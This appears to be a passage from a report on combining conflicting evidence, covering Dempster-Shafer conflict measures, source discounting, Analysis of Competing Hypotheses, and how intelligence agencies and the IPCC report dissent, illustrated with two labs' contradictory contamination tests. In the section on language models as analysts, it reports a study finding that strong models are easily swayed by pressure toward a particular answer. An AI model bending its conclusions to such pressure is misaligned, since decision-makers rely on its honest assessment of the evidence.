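In the even-chance case, K is 0.5 although the labs' reports are identical, which is not far below the 0.64 for two labs that contradict each other. K is the probability that two claims conflict when one is drawn at random from each source, and claims drawn from two evenly balanced sources conflict half the time.

K also rises with the number of sources. Ten labs that each put 0.8 on "contaminated", 0.1 on "clean" and 0.1 on "either" agree perfectly, but their combined K is 0.65, about the same as for the two opposed labs. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013) explain in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* that K tends towards 1 as sources accumulate and no longer shows whether anything is wrong.

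Developers of language models have started using K to detect conflicts. *ERA* (2026) calculates K between a model's own knowledge and the text it retrieved, and treats a high value as a sign of likely hallucination. But if the model and the text both gave evenly balanced support for and against an answer, K would be high even though they did not conflict.

An alternative is to measure the *distance* between two sets of masses. The most common version, by Anne-Laure Jousselme and colleagues, is

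d = √[½ (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ D (m₁ − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ list the two sources' masses, and D contains the similarity of each pair of sets, which is the number of answers they share divided by the number of distinct answers in the two sets combined. "Contaminated" and "clean" therefore have similarity 0, and "contaminated" and "either" have similarity 1/2. The two labs' masses on "contaminated" and "clean" each differ by 0.8, so d = √[½ (0.64 + 0.64)] = 0.8. If two sources assign the same masses, d is 0.

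Distance has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when two sources don't contradict each other. Lab A, for example, is 0.57 away from a lab that has no result. Martin therefore proposes multiplying the distance by a factor that falls to zero when one source's claims all fit inside the other's.

| Pair of sources | K | Distance | Martin's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A and Lab B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
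| Two labs with 0.5 on each answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab A and a lab with no result | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

Martin's measure ranks the three pairs correctly, but the added factor depends only on which sets have any mass, not how much. It halves the score for Lab A and Lab B because both assigned some mass to "either", and it would do the same if they had assigned 0.001 instead of 0.2. The table uses the stricter of Martin's two ways of counting overlap. With the looser one, the labs would score 0, because every claim is contained in "either". Martin acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed on a measure.

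Lefèvre and Elouedi use the distance between sources to make K a useful warning of disagreement again. Their rule keeps the conflict when sources are far apart and, like Dempster's rule, rescales it away when they are similar. If the distance itself sets the share to keep, the rule would keep a conflict of 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.51, for the two labs and none for labs with identical reports. For two labs, printing both reports is simpler and shows more, but a warning like this is more useful when there are fifty sources.

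### Discounting unreliable sources

If a system knows that a source is unreliable, it can *discount* the source before combining it with others. It multiplies the source's masses by a reliability r between 0 and 1, and moves the remainder to "either":

m′(A) = r × m(A) for every set A except "either"

m′(either) = 1 − r × (1 − m(either))

If Lab B's reliability is 0.5, its mass on "clean" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and its undecided mass rises to 0.6. Dempster's rule then gives a range of 0.71 to 0.88 for contamination, and the manager should hold the batch. Discounting is more cautious than reversing the lab's result, because an unreliable report of "clean" isn't evidence of contamination.

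The reliability figure, r, should come from a source independent of the dispute it is used to settle. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to discounting as an ad hoc repair after Dempster's rule has produced a strange answer. The criticism is fair, because someone who can choose r after seeing the result can get almost any answer they want.

When no track record exists, Martin suggests estimating reliability from the conflict itself, so that a source far from the others counts for less. One of his formulas is r = √(1 − d²), where r is a source's reliability and d is its distance from the others. The two labs are 0.8 apart, so each gets a reliability of 0.6, and the combined range widens from 0.44–0.56 to 0.32–0.68 because the disagreement is now treated as ignorance, as it is under Yager's rule.

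With three labs, the method favours the majority. If a third lab agrees with Lab A and reliability is calculated from average distances, Lab B's reliability stays at 0.6 while the other two rise to 0.92. Favouring the majority would be a mistake if the two agreeing labs had used the same faulty kit. Lefèvre and Elouedi point out that a lone dissenting source may be broken or may have information the others lack, as when only one sensor has a clear view of a target behind an obstacle. They want the conflict to reach a person, who can find out which explanation is right.

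A track record is a better basis for weighting sources, if one exists. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases in which the combined answer was wrong. It lowers the weight of sources that supported the wrong answer and raises the weight of those that supported the right one. It does this separately for different kinds of case, because a source can be dependable in one setting and misleading in another.

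On 16 datasets, the full method ranked better on average than eight other evidence-theory methods and three standard machine-learning methods. Removing the track records hurt performance more than removing any other component. However, the sources were decision trees, a simple kind of prediction program, and the researchers knew the right answers to the past cases. A food company could keep such records for its regular labs, but a system usually has no record for a web page it has just found.

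### Tests on robot maps and language models

One of the most careful comparisons of evidence theory with Bayesian fusion comes from mobile robotics. A robot often stores its map as a grid of cells, and each laser reading is evidence that a cell is occupied or free. The Bayesian method adds the log-odds from the readings, which is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios.

Earlier studies reported advantages for evidence theory over Bayesian methods, but they chose the strength of each reading separately for the two methods. Berlenko and Krinkin found that this choice could determine which method did better. In their first experiment, with three simulated robots, evidence theory produced boundaries between occupied and free space that were 12% sharper than the Bayesian method's. After Berlenko and Krinkin matched the methods so that any single reading gave the same pignistic probability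 as the Bayesian one, evidence theory's boundaries were 22% less sharp than the Bayesian method's.

After matching, the Bayesian method beat Dempster's rule on every measure in all 15 runs of every main simulation, though the differences were mostly small. With one robot, it classified 99.25% of cells correctly and Dempster's rule 99.12%. With three robots, the figures were 98.5% and 97.4%. The Bayesian method was also 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate on laser data from two real buildings. In a route-planning test, both maps led to a route in 99.8% of cases. Yager's rule did worse than Dempster's, with boundaries 24% to 31% less sharp in simulation, because it left too many disputed cells undecided.

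The ranking partly depends on how the researchers matched the readings. In the one-robot simulation, Dempster's rule drew slightly sharper boundaries in all 15 runs when they matched the readings by plausibility instead. Dempster's rule also had the lower squared error in this test according to the paper's results section, but the Bayesian method did according to its conclusion. The reported difference fits the results section.

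A system that only needs one probability for a yes-or-no question therefore has little reason to prefer Dempster's rule. But Berlenko and Krinkin didn't evaluate the ranges from belief to plausibility, which are the main reason to use evidence theory. They also left out cells with few observations, where the ranges would be widest. Their results can't show whether an overseer would make better decisions with a range.

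They also describe earlier work in which conflict itself was useful. If a robot's readings first show that a cell is occupied and later that it is free, the conflict K between them is high, and the most likely explanation is that both readings were correct and something moved. A system could similarly treat a high K between an old web page and a new one as a sign that a fact has changed.

Researchers have recently applied the theory to groups of language models. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses the theory's combination rules in debates between models to merge each model's evidence with that of selected peers. It also lists other projects that merge the verdicts of several AI judges. Dempster's rule assumes that sources are independent, but models that share training data rarely are, so the rule could assign far too much belief to a mistake they share.

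*EvidentialRAG* uses evidence theory to decide how a retrieval system should answer. The system extracts possible answers from the retrieved passages, scores the evidence for each, and combines the scores while keeping unresolved conflict as uncertainty. Depending on the result, it answers directly, describes the conflict in its answer, or declines to answer.

Treating conflict as uncertainty risks repeating the problem with Yager's rule. The split and untested cases could both get high uncertainty scores, although the manager needs to see both results in the split case and to be told that the untested case has none. EvidentialRAG reduces this risk by giving the language model a summary of the evidence as well as the score. The summary would show support for both "contaminated" and "clean" in the split case, and for neither in the untested case.

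## Laying out the evidence with structured analytic techniques

Bayesian fusion and evidence theory both start with a list of possible answers and a number from each source. Structured analytic techniques deal with earlier questions, such as whether the list is complete and which evidence would help choose between the answers. Heuer (1999) based the advice in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* on psychological research into human judgement. He designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) mainly to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and play down the rest.

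### How ACH works

These are the eight steps in the version that Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that only one of them can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows. Work along each row and rate how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (highly consistent).
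4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one whose total is closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine them.

For the two labs, the first table is short:

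| Evidence | Contaminated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A reports 0.9 | +2 | −2 |
| Lab B reports 0.1 | −2 | +2 |
| **Score (negative ratings only)** | **−2** | **−2** |

The scores tie. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, told participants to read a tie as "about equally probable", which puts the manager back at 0.5. The hypotheses would also tie in the even-chance case, where both rows contain only zeros, and in the untested case, where there are no rows. The ranking is therefore no more informative than the average, but the three tables look completely different.

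Some ACH software also weights each row by the reliability and relevance of the evidence. In the version that Karvetski and Mandel used, a "very inconsistent" rating takes 4 points off a hypothesis's score if the evidence is highly reliable and relevant, but only 2 if its reliability is low. If the manager had good grounds to rate Lab B's reliability as low, "clean" would score −4 and "contaminated" −2, which would break the tie.

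The table is more useful when it sends the manager back to the first step to ask what could have produced both reports. Perhaps the whole batch is contaminated and Lab B's test missed it, or the whole batch is clean and Lab A's test gave a false alarm. A third possibility is that only part of the batch is contaminated, and the labs took their samples from different places. Each of these explanations accounts for both reports, so the reports no longer help to choose between them, and step 4 removes both rows. The manager needs other evidence. Suppose the labs' records provide three more facts:

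| Evidence | All contaminated, Lab B wrong | All clean, Lab A wrong | Partly contaminated, both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs sampled different pallets | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Lab A's test correctly cleared a sample known to be clean | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Lab B's test correctly flagged a sample known to be contaminated | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Score (negative ratings only)** | **−1** | **−1** | **0** |

The third explanation now ranks first, so the manager could hold the pallets that Lab A sampled and test the rest. This option didn't come up in the previous two sections because the calculations there treated the batch as either wholly contaminated or wholly clean. The sensitivity check in step 6 also shows that the ranking depends on which instrument Lab B used for its check. If it used a different instrument, the last row no longer counts, and the first explanation ties with the third. The manager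 should find out before relying on the ranking.

ACH doesn't supply the third explanation, however. Somebody has to think of it, and the method gives little guidance on how to choose hypotheses.

### Problems with the score

Mandel and colleagues give an example of how ACH's scoring rule can go wrong. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for five pieces of evidence, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A fits four of the five pieces very well, while B fits almost none. But ACH counts only the negative ratings, so B wins with a score of −1 to A's −2.

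This is indefensible as probability because evidence that fits a hypothesis should count in its favour. To see how much is lost, suppose the ratings from +2 down to −2 mean that the evidence had a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true. If the five items are independent, the chance of seeing all of them is

A: 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

B: 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.026

If A and B started out equally likely, A is now 2.5 times as likely as B. ACH's ranking would be right only if the last item had less than a 4% chance of appearing under A.

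Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. He was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. But "this batch is contaminated" is a claim about one case, and a single negative test rarely rules it out.

The ratings themselves are also loose. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and three items count more strongly against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. But they differ on how strong evidence must be to earn a −2, so their totals for B are −6, −5 and −3. The first analyst ranks A as more likely, the second has a tie and the third ranks B as more likely, although they agree about the evidence. (The paper gives the first and third rankings the wrong way round.)

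ACH also has no step for base rates. The scores in the second table for the two labs would be the same even if Lab A gave false alarms every week and Lab B had never missed a contaminated batch.

### Assumptions, advocates and teams

Another technique, the *key assumptions check*, lists what must be true for the conclusion to hold and tests each item. In the labs' case, the list might include that both labs tested the right batch, used representative samples and worked independently. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes a CIA paper built this way. The CIA paper identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each one, it gave the evidence on both sides, the gaps in information and what would follow if the assumption were wrong. An appendix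 gave the level of confidence in each assumption, including dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

In *devil's advocacy*, someone argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe it. If the manager were about to hold the batch, the advocate would make the best case for shipping it. This can add a counterargument that nobody else would have raised, but the evidence for the technique is weak. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy didn't necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred.

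With *competing teams*, often called Team A and Team B, each group develops a different hypothesis as fully as it can. One team could explain why Lab A is right and the other why Lab B is. Artner and colleagues found that a CIA paper of this kind avoided the bland compromises of some jointly agreed reports. But the paper didn't include whether analysts really disagreed or had only taken sides for the exercise, whether one view had more support, or which future events would favour either view. Without that information, two equally long chapters can easily create false balance.

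### Experiments on ACH

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), Heuer sets out the method and calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Mandel and colleagues point out that the US government's handbook also describes ACH as highly effective but cites no evidence. They tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day course and then use the method, and let the other half work however they liked.

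The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 features were in each tribe, such as being employed or speaking a certain language. They also knew which of those features the man had. If the features are independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31.

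| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between the analysts' ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random answers had an average error of 0.33, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from ACH look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that ACH does harm.

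The last row shows that analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which evidence mattered. This didn't make their probabilities more accurate, and Mandel and colleagues think the scoring rule may be part of the reason.

That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the analysts ignored the rule. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the same analysts' written work and found that only 5 of the 25 ACH users added up the negative ratings alone. Nineteen combined positive and negative ratings, which is more sensible. Only 12% of ACH users took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 52% of the other group. 80% of ACH users gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with 3 of the 16 other analysts who ranked all four. Ties like the one between the two labs seem to be common with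 this method.

Dhami and colleagues also found that 14 of the 25 analysts in the comparison group drew a table with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows without being told to. The experiment is therefore a better test of ACH training and scoring than of the table.

Karvetski and Mandel used evidence that looked more like real intelligence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases in which a graffiti writer was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and two informants, with ratings for the informants' reliability and the credibility of what they said. In one case, the background check and an informant of unknown reliability both suggested that the suspect was a street artist, but a completely reliable informant said he was a gang member.

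Such evidence has no exact right answer, so the experiment measured whether people's judgements were coherent. ACH did not make them more coherent. People in both groups gave the two hypotheses probabilities that added up to more than 1. When people saw the same case again with the roles reversed, ACH users' answers shifted by 0.22 on average and the others' by 0.18, a gap just short of statistical significance. When ACH users had rated a piece of evidence no better than a coin toss, they still gave it about 30% of the weight of perfectly reliable evidence, so several worthless reports could outweigh one good one.

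Repeated evidence causes a similar problem. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH users in that experiment counted two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence, and did so even more when the redundancy was easier to see. If each of the ten copies of Lab B's press release gets its own row, "contaminated" scores −20 and "clean" only −2, so a system should group pages by origin before assigning rows.

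Other ways of structuring evidence may work better. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), brief training made 43 analysts' probabilities more coherent. The training used tree diagrams of counts instead of ratings. For example, if Lab A reports 0.9 for 60 of 100 contaminated batches and 20 of 100 clean ones, then 60 of the 80 batches with that report, or 75%, are contaminated. The analysts took the follow-up test immediately after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

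### The gain from averaging

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers after collecting them. They first adjusted each person's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 1. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so each falls by 0.05. The adjustment reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts with equal weights, as in a linear pool, which reduced the error to 0.09. Together, the two steps removed 61% of the original error. Groups of three analysts were enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

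Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because it pulls them towards 0.25 for each tribe, and the correct probabilities weren't very far from that. Someone who knew nothing about the captured man and answered 0.25 for all four tribes would have had an error of 0.135, which is 41% below the analysts' original error. But averaging brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it didn't do for random answers. So the analysts' combined judgement contained information that was hard to see in their individual answers.

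Some support for averaging comes from actual intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues cite a classified US prediction market in which analysts' combined forecasts were more accurate than those from ordinary analysis. However, Mandel (2019) later advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of that comparison, and of the idea that the wisdom of crowds explained the result.

Averaging worked in the tribe experiment because the analysts had the same facts but made different mistakes, many of which cancelled out. The two labs have different findings. Their probabilities are already coherent, and averaging them only gives 0.5 again.

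### The case for structured techniques

Defenders of ACH can object that these experiments were unrealistic, since real analysts rarely receive a complete list of hypotheses or exact percentages for every piece of evidence. Mandel and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why a method that fails on such tidy problems should work on messier ones.

Their reply is fair about the scoring, but it doesn't cover the search for hypotheses. The experiments gave people all the possible answers, so they couldn't test whether a table helps someone think of a new one, which was its main benefit for the two labs. They also tested people working alone, although Artner and colleagues stress that these techniques are meant for groups. Whether groups benefit is still unknown. Dhami and colleagues mention one study in which nine groups of three used a shared version of ACH and still showed confirmation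 bias.

Another defence is that structured techniques have a purpose besides accuracy. An article from Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, argues that a structured assessment leaves a record that others can review, compare and revise as events develop. The quality manager could use the record to see which row would change if Lab B's instrument turned out to be faulty. However, a record is useful only if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that didn't match their own tables.

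Artner and colleagues reviewed 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 and found that six clearly used a structured technique. Three used alternative scenarios, and the other three used warning indicators, an assumptions check and competing teams. None was built around analysis of competing hypotheses. Across the study's samples from several agencies, papers that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, while papers that didn't tended to assume that current trends would continue.

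This support is modest because the samples were small, the reviewers relied on their own judgement of quality, and they didn't check whether the papers' conclusions proved right. The reviewers also doubted that senior officials would have time to follow the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes without a clear overall conclusion. A busy quality manager may not have time to work through a large table either.

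### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in an ACH table in seconds, which removes one common complaint, that the techniques take too long. The results so far are mixed. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang et al., 2026) took 988 cases from research papers, accident investigations, financial analyses and similar documents, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings like those of chess players. The resulting overall ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts.

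The models worked either directly or with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH, that they could choose from. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, when 365 points separated the best model from the worst. How much the techniques helped or hurt a model had almost no relationship to how good it was without them. The models could combine several techniques, so the results don't isolate the effect of ACH.

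The extra steps sometimes narrowed the list of hypotheses, which was one cause of failure. In the labs' case, a model might drop the hypothesis that the batch is partly contaminated because "contaminated" and "clean" each fit one lab's report more neatly. A system can guard against this by saving the first list and requiring a reason for every hypothesis it removes.

Models may also be unreliable in assigned roles. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular answer. A model playing devil's advocate or a member of Team B is under that kind of pressure. It therefore seems safer to have separate copies of a model argue each side and to leave the final assessment to one with no assigned side.

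*GroundWork* (2026) gives more of the work to a person. In one example, an intelligence analyst writes two competing five-year forecasts. The software sets out the claims and evidence for each and checks both against a collection of documents. The paper evaluates the tool with worked examples and comments from experts, so it doesn't show whether people reach better conclusions with it.

### Keeping both the average and the reasons

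Averaging is better supported than ACH as a way to improve accuracy, but it removes the reasons for each judgement. A table keeps the reasons but scores them badly. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) explores the idea that combining a crowd with a structured method could improve intelligence reports. A report for the quality manager could similarly include a pooled probability and a table, without using the table's score.

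The order of the work may matter. Karvetski and Mandel report that, in the experiment with redundant evidence, people's averaged judgements were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the gap grew with group size. A system that consults several experts or models should therefore collect their probabilities before showing them a table. It can then use the table to record why the probabilities differ and which new evidence, such as the labs' sampling records, would help settle the question.

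## Writing a report that keeps the disagreement visible

The earlier steps produce far more than a quality manager will read: two probabilities, a pooled figure, a table of evidence, and perhaps a range and a conflict mass. The system has to fit what matters onto about a page. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have written such pages for decades, and some of their best and worst attempts are public.

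### How intelligence reports show dissent

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203) require US analysts to consider significant differences in judgement, such as those between two agencies, and point them out to readers. This rule is one sentence long and prescribes no format, so an agency could satisfy it with two pages of argument or a footnote. The directive's other rules are more useful for layout. A report should open with its main message, describe the quality of its sources, separate information from assumptions and name developments that would change the judgement. It must also put confidence levels and likelihoods in separate sentences to avoid confusion.

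The clearest example of why format matters predates the directive. The declassified parts of the U.S. intelligence community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a joint estimate completed that October, show three dissents in three formats. The State Department's intelligence bureau had two paragraphs of its own at the end of the summary, and the estimate's opening judgement on nuclear weapons pointed readers to them. The Energy Department had one sentence in parentheses. The Air Force's intelligence director had a bullet point disputing that Iraq's new drones were mainly for chemical and biological attacks.

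Most agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because it was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department agreed that the programme had restarted but thought the tubes probably weren't part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that the programme had restarted, and considered the tubes far more likely to be for artillery rockets. Its reasons included the very large quantities, the way the tubes were tested, Iraq's unusual lack of secrecy about them and the Energy Department's technical assessment.

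A count of agencies for and against would have misled readers. The State Department relied partly on the Energy Department's experts on the tubes, so the two dissents weren't fully independent, and the Energy Department sided with the majority on the programme as a whole. Readers needed to know who disputed which claim and why, and the classified summary mostly included this. The estimate handled the uranium claims less well. It described reports of a deal with Niger on page 24, but the State Department's view that claims of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84.

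A week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released a public version of the intelligence estimate on Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts. The public version omitted the three departments' dissents. Where agencies had disagreed, it used phrases such as "most analysts assess", and it gave a reason for the disagreement only once. It also dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings, which presented judgements as facts, and removed the box that listed confidence levels. The public version also left out an estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile, so not every change made Iraq look more dangerous.

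"Most analysts" was a poor substitute for the dissents. Whole agencies had objected, including one with technical expertise in centrifuges, but the phrase suggests that only a few individuals disagreed. Searches after the invasion found no weapons of mass destruction. That doesn't mean a minority is usually right, and the Energy Department was in the majority on the programme. But people who read only the public version could not weigh the objections.

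### The origins of COVID-19

A much better model is the summary that ODNI published in 2021 on how the COVID-19 pandemic began. It starts with the points on which agencies agreed, including that the virus wasn't developed as a biological weapon and that both natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory incident were plausible origins. It then sets out each position:

- Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure, with low confidence. They gave weight to the many ways people could have caught the virus from animals and to signs that Chinese officials had no advance knowledge of it.
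- One agency favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence. It gave weight to the inherent risks of research on coronaviruses.
- Three agencies couldn't settle on either without more information.

The summary attributes most of the disagreement to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports and scientific papers, and to gaps in both. It also describes what might change the agencies' views, such as information on the earliest cases that pointed to a particular place or a risk at work.

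A single score would have left out two details. The one agency that favoured a laboratory origin was more confident than any agency in the larger group. The three undecided agencies included both a split case and an even-chance case, because some of their analysts favoured a natural origin, some favoured a laboratory and some thought the two equally likely.

The summary still leaves out the agencies' names and any probabilities, which the quality manager would want. Without probabilities, "most likely" could mean 55% or 80%.

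The positions later changed. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in June 2023 the council and four agencies still favoured natural exposure, while two others, including the Energy Department's intelligence office, did not. According to Rappler's *No direct evidence COVID started in Wuhan lab*, the CIA and one other agency remained undecided. In January 2025 the CIA moved to the laboratory side with low confidence. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the agency based the change on fresh analysis of existing intelligence, not on new intelligence. The CIA still considered both origins plausible.

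| Date | Natural exposure | Laboratory incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| June 2023 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| January 2025, if only the CIA moved | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The agencies in this table shared much of their information, so their positions are closer to different readings of the same evidence than to separate test results, and they shouldn't be counted as votes. The laboratory column grew in 2025 because one agency reconsidered old evidence. A report that tracks positions over time should state whether each change came from new evidence or from a new reading of old evidence.

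Some later official statements present only one side. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". ODNI's *Reports & Publications 2026* (2026) refers to the virus's "lab-leak origins" as a fact in a notice about newly released documents. But U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that in one of those documents, from May 2020, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave equal weight to three scenarios: natural emergence, the accidental release of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the accidental release of a modified one.

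If equal weight means equal probability, a laboratory origin had a probability of 2/3 in that assessment, because two of the three scenarios involve a laboratory. An analyst who gave equal weight to "natural" and "laboratory" would put it at 1/2. Recording both assessments only as "undecided" would lose this difference, so an AI system should also record the list of possibilities each source used.

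Disagreement can also disappear before anyone writes the report. A CIA officer, James Erdman, told a Senate committee in 2026 that managers had altered or buried analysts' conclusions that favoured a laboratory leak. A CIA spokesperson called his testimony "dishonest political theater". The Washington Times (2026) reported similar allegations that analysts with alternative views suffered career setbacks, and ODNI has referred several of the allegations to an inspector general. Nobody has settled these claims in public. If they are true, a better report format wouldn't have helped, because the dissenting views never reached the people writing the summary.

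### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a simpler system that separates evidence from agreement, which a confidence rating usually merges. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. The nine combinations form a grid, in which confidence rises as evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases.

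Rated this way, the food batches look different from one another:

| Case | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Split | medium | low |
| Even-chance, based on long records | robust | high |
| Even-chance, because both instruments failed | limited | high |
| Untested | none | nothing to compare |

The guidance also forbids using the phrase "about as likely as not", which covers probabilities from 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Authors should use the evidence and agreement ratings instead.

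The benefit disappears if authors merge the two ratings again. When a finding has robust evidence but low agreement, or limited evidence but high agreement, authors following the guidance should assign a single confidence level where possible. An active dispute and a consensus based on limited evidence could then both be labeled "medium confidence". An AI system should always print both ratings. The scales also overlap slightly because consistency makes evidence more robust, so contradictory lab results lower both ratings.

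Some of the IPCC's advice on procedure would suit a system that consults several models. The IPCC advises authors to write down their own assessments before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. It also advises them to decide early which topics may need a range of views and which need a collective finding, and to agree on a fair process before any argument begins. A system's designers could fix the rules for showing disagreement before they see which model's answer the rules would favour.

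The panel also keeps an unusually full record of objections. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a workshop and not endorsed by the panel, explains that authors must either accept each outside comment on a draft or give a reason for rejecting it. The IPCC then publishes all the comments and responses. Its short summary for policymakers is weaker in this respect, because governments negotiate it line by line and authors may then adjust the full report to match.

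The 2010 guidance is still current. The workshop paper cites it as the basis for confidence statements and reproduces its grid. But *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that authors applied the guidance inconsistently and that the differences between its three scales (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remain unclear.

### Six formats for the same two labs

An AI system could present the labs' results to the manager in at least six ways. Adding a fourth case to the original three helps to compare them. In the *imprecise* case, both labs agree that the chance of contamination is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9 and can't narrow the range.

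| Format | Split | Even-chance | Untested | Imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Score and disagreement figure | 0.5, 0.53 bits | 0.5, 0 bits | 0.5, 0 bits | 0.5, 0 bits |
| Plot of each source | a dot at 0.1 and a dot at 0.9 | two dots at 0.5 | empty | two identical bars |
| Table of positions | two opposing rows | one row with two labs | no rows | one row with two labs and a range |
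| Dissent note | possible, but unclear whose view is the dissent | none | none | none |

The single score doesn't separate the untested case from the even-chance case, or disagreement from imprecision. A range makes the first distinction but not the second, which matters because the manager would respond differently to disagreement than to imprecision. If two labs conflict, an audit can show which is right. If they agree on everything they know, an audit can do little, and the manager would need a more precise test.

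Adding a *disagreement figure* to the score makes the split case stand out, but the other three cases look the same if the system fills in 0.5 where it has no evidence and uses the midpoint of a range. The figure also doesn't change with the number of sources. Fifty labs reporting 0.9 and fifty reporting 0.1 would give the same score of 0.5 and disagreement figure of 0.53 bits as the original two labs. A manager who learns that Lab B's instrument is broken still can't remove that lab's result.

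A *plot* of every source lets a manager tell all four cases apart at a glance. It also works well with many sources, because it shows whether they form two groups or one wide spread. But every source looks equally reliable on a plot, so ten copies of Lab B's press release would appear as an impressive cluster unless the system first grouped them by origin. A plot also doesn't show why the sources disagree.

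A *table of positions* can include that reason, along with the names of the sources and the kind of evidence each one has. It takes longer to read. Rows of equal size can also suggest equal support, so the table needs a column for the number of independent sources behind each position.

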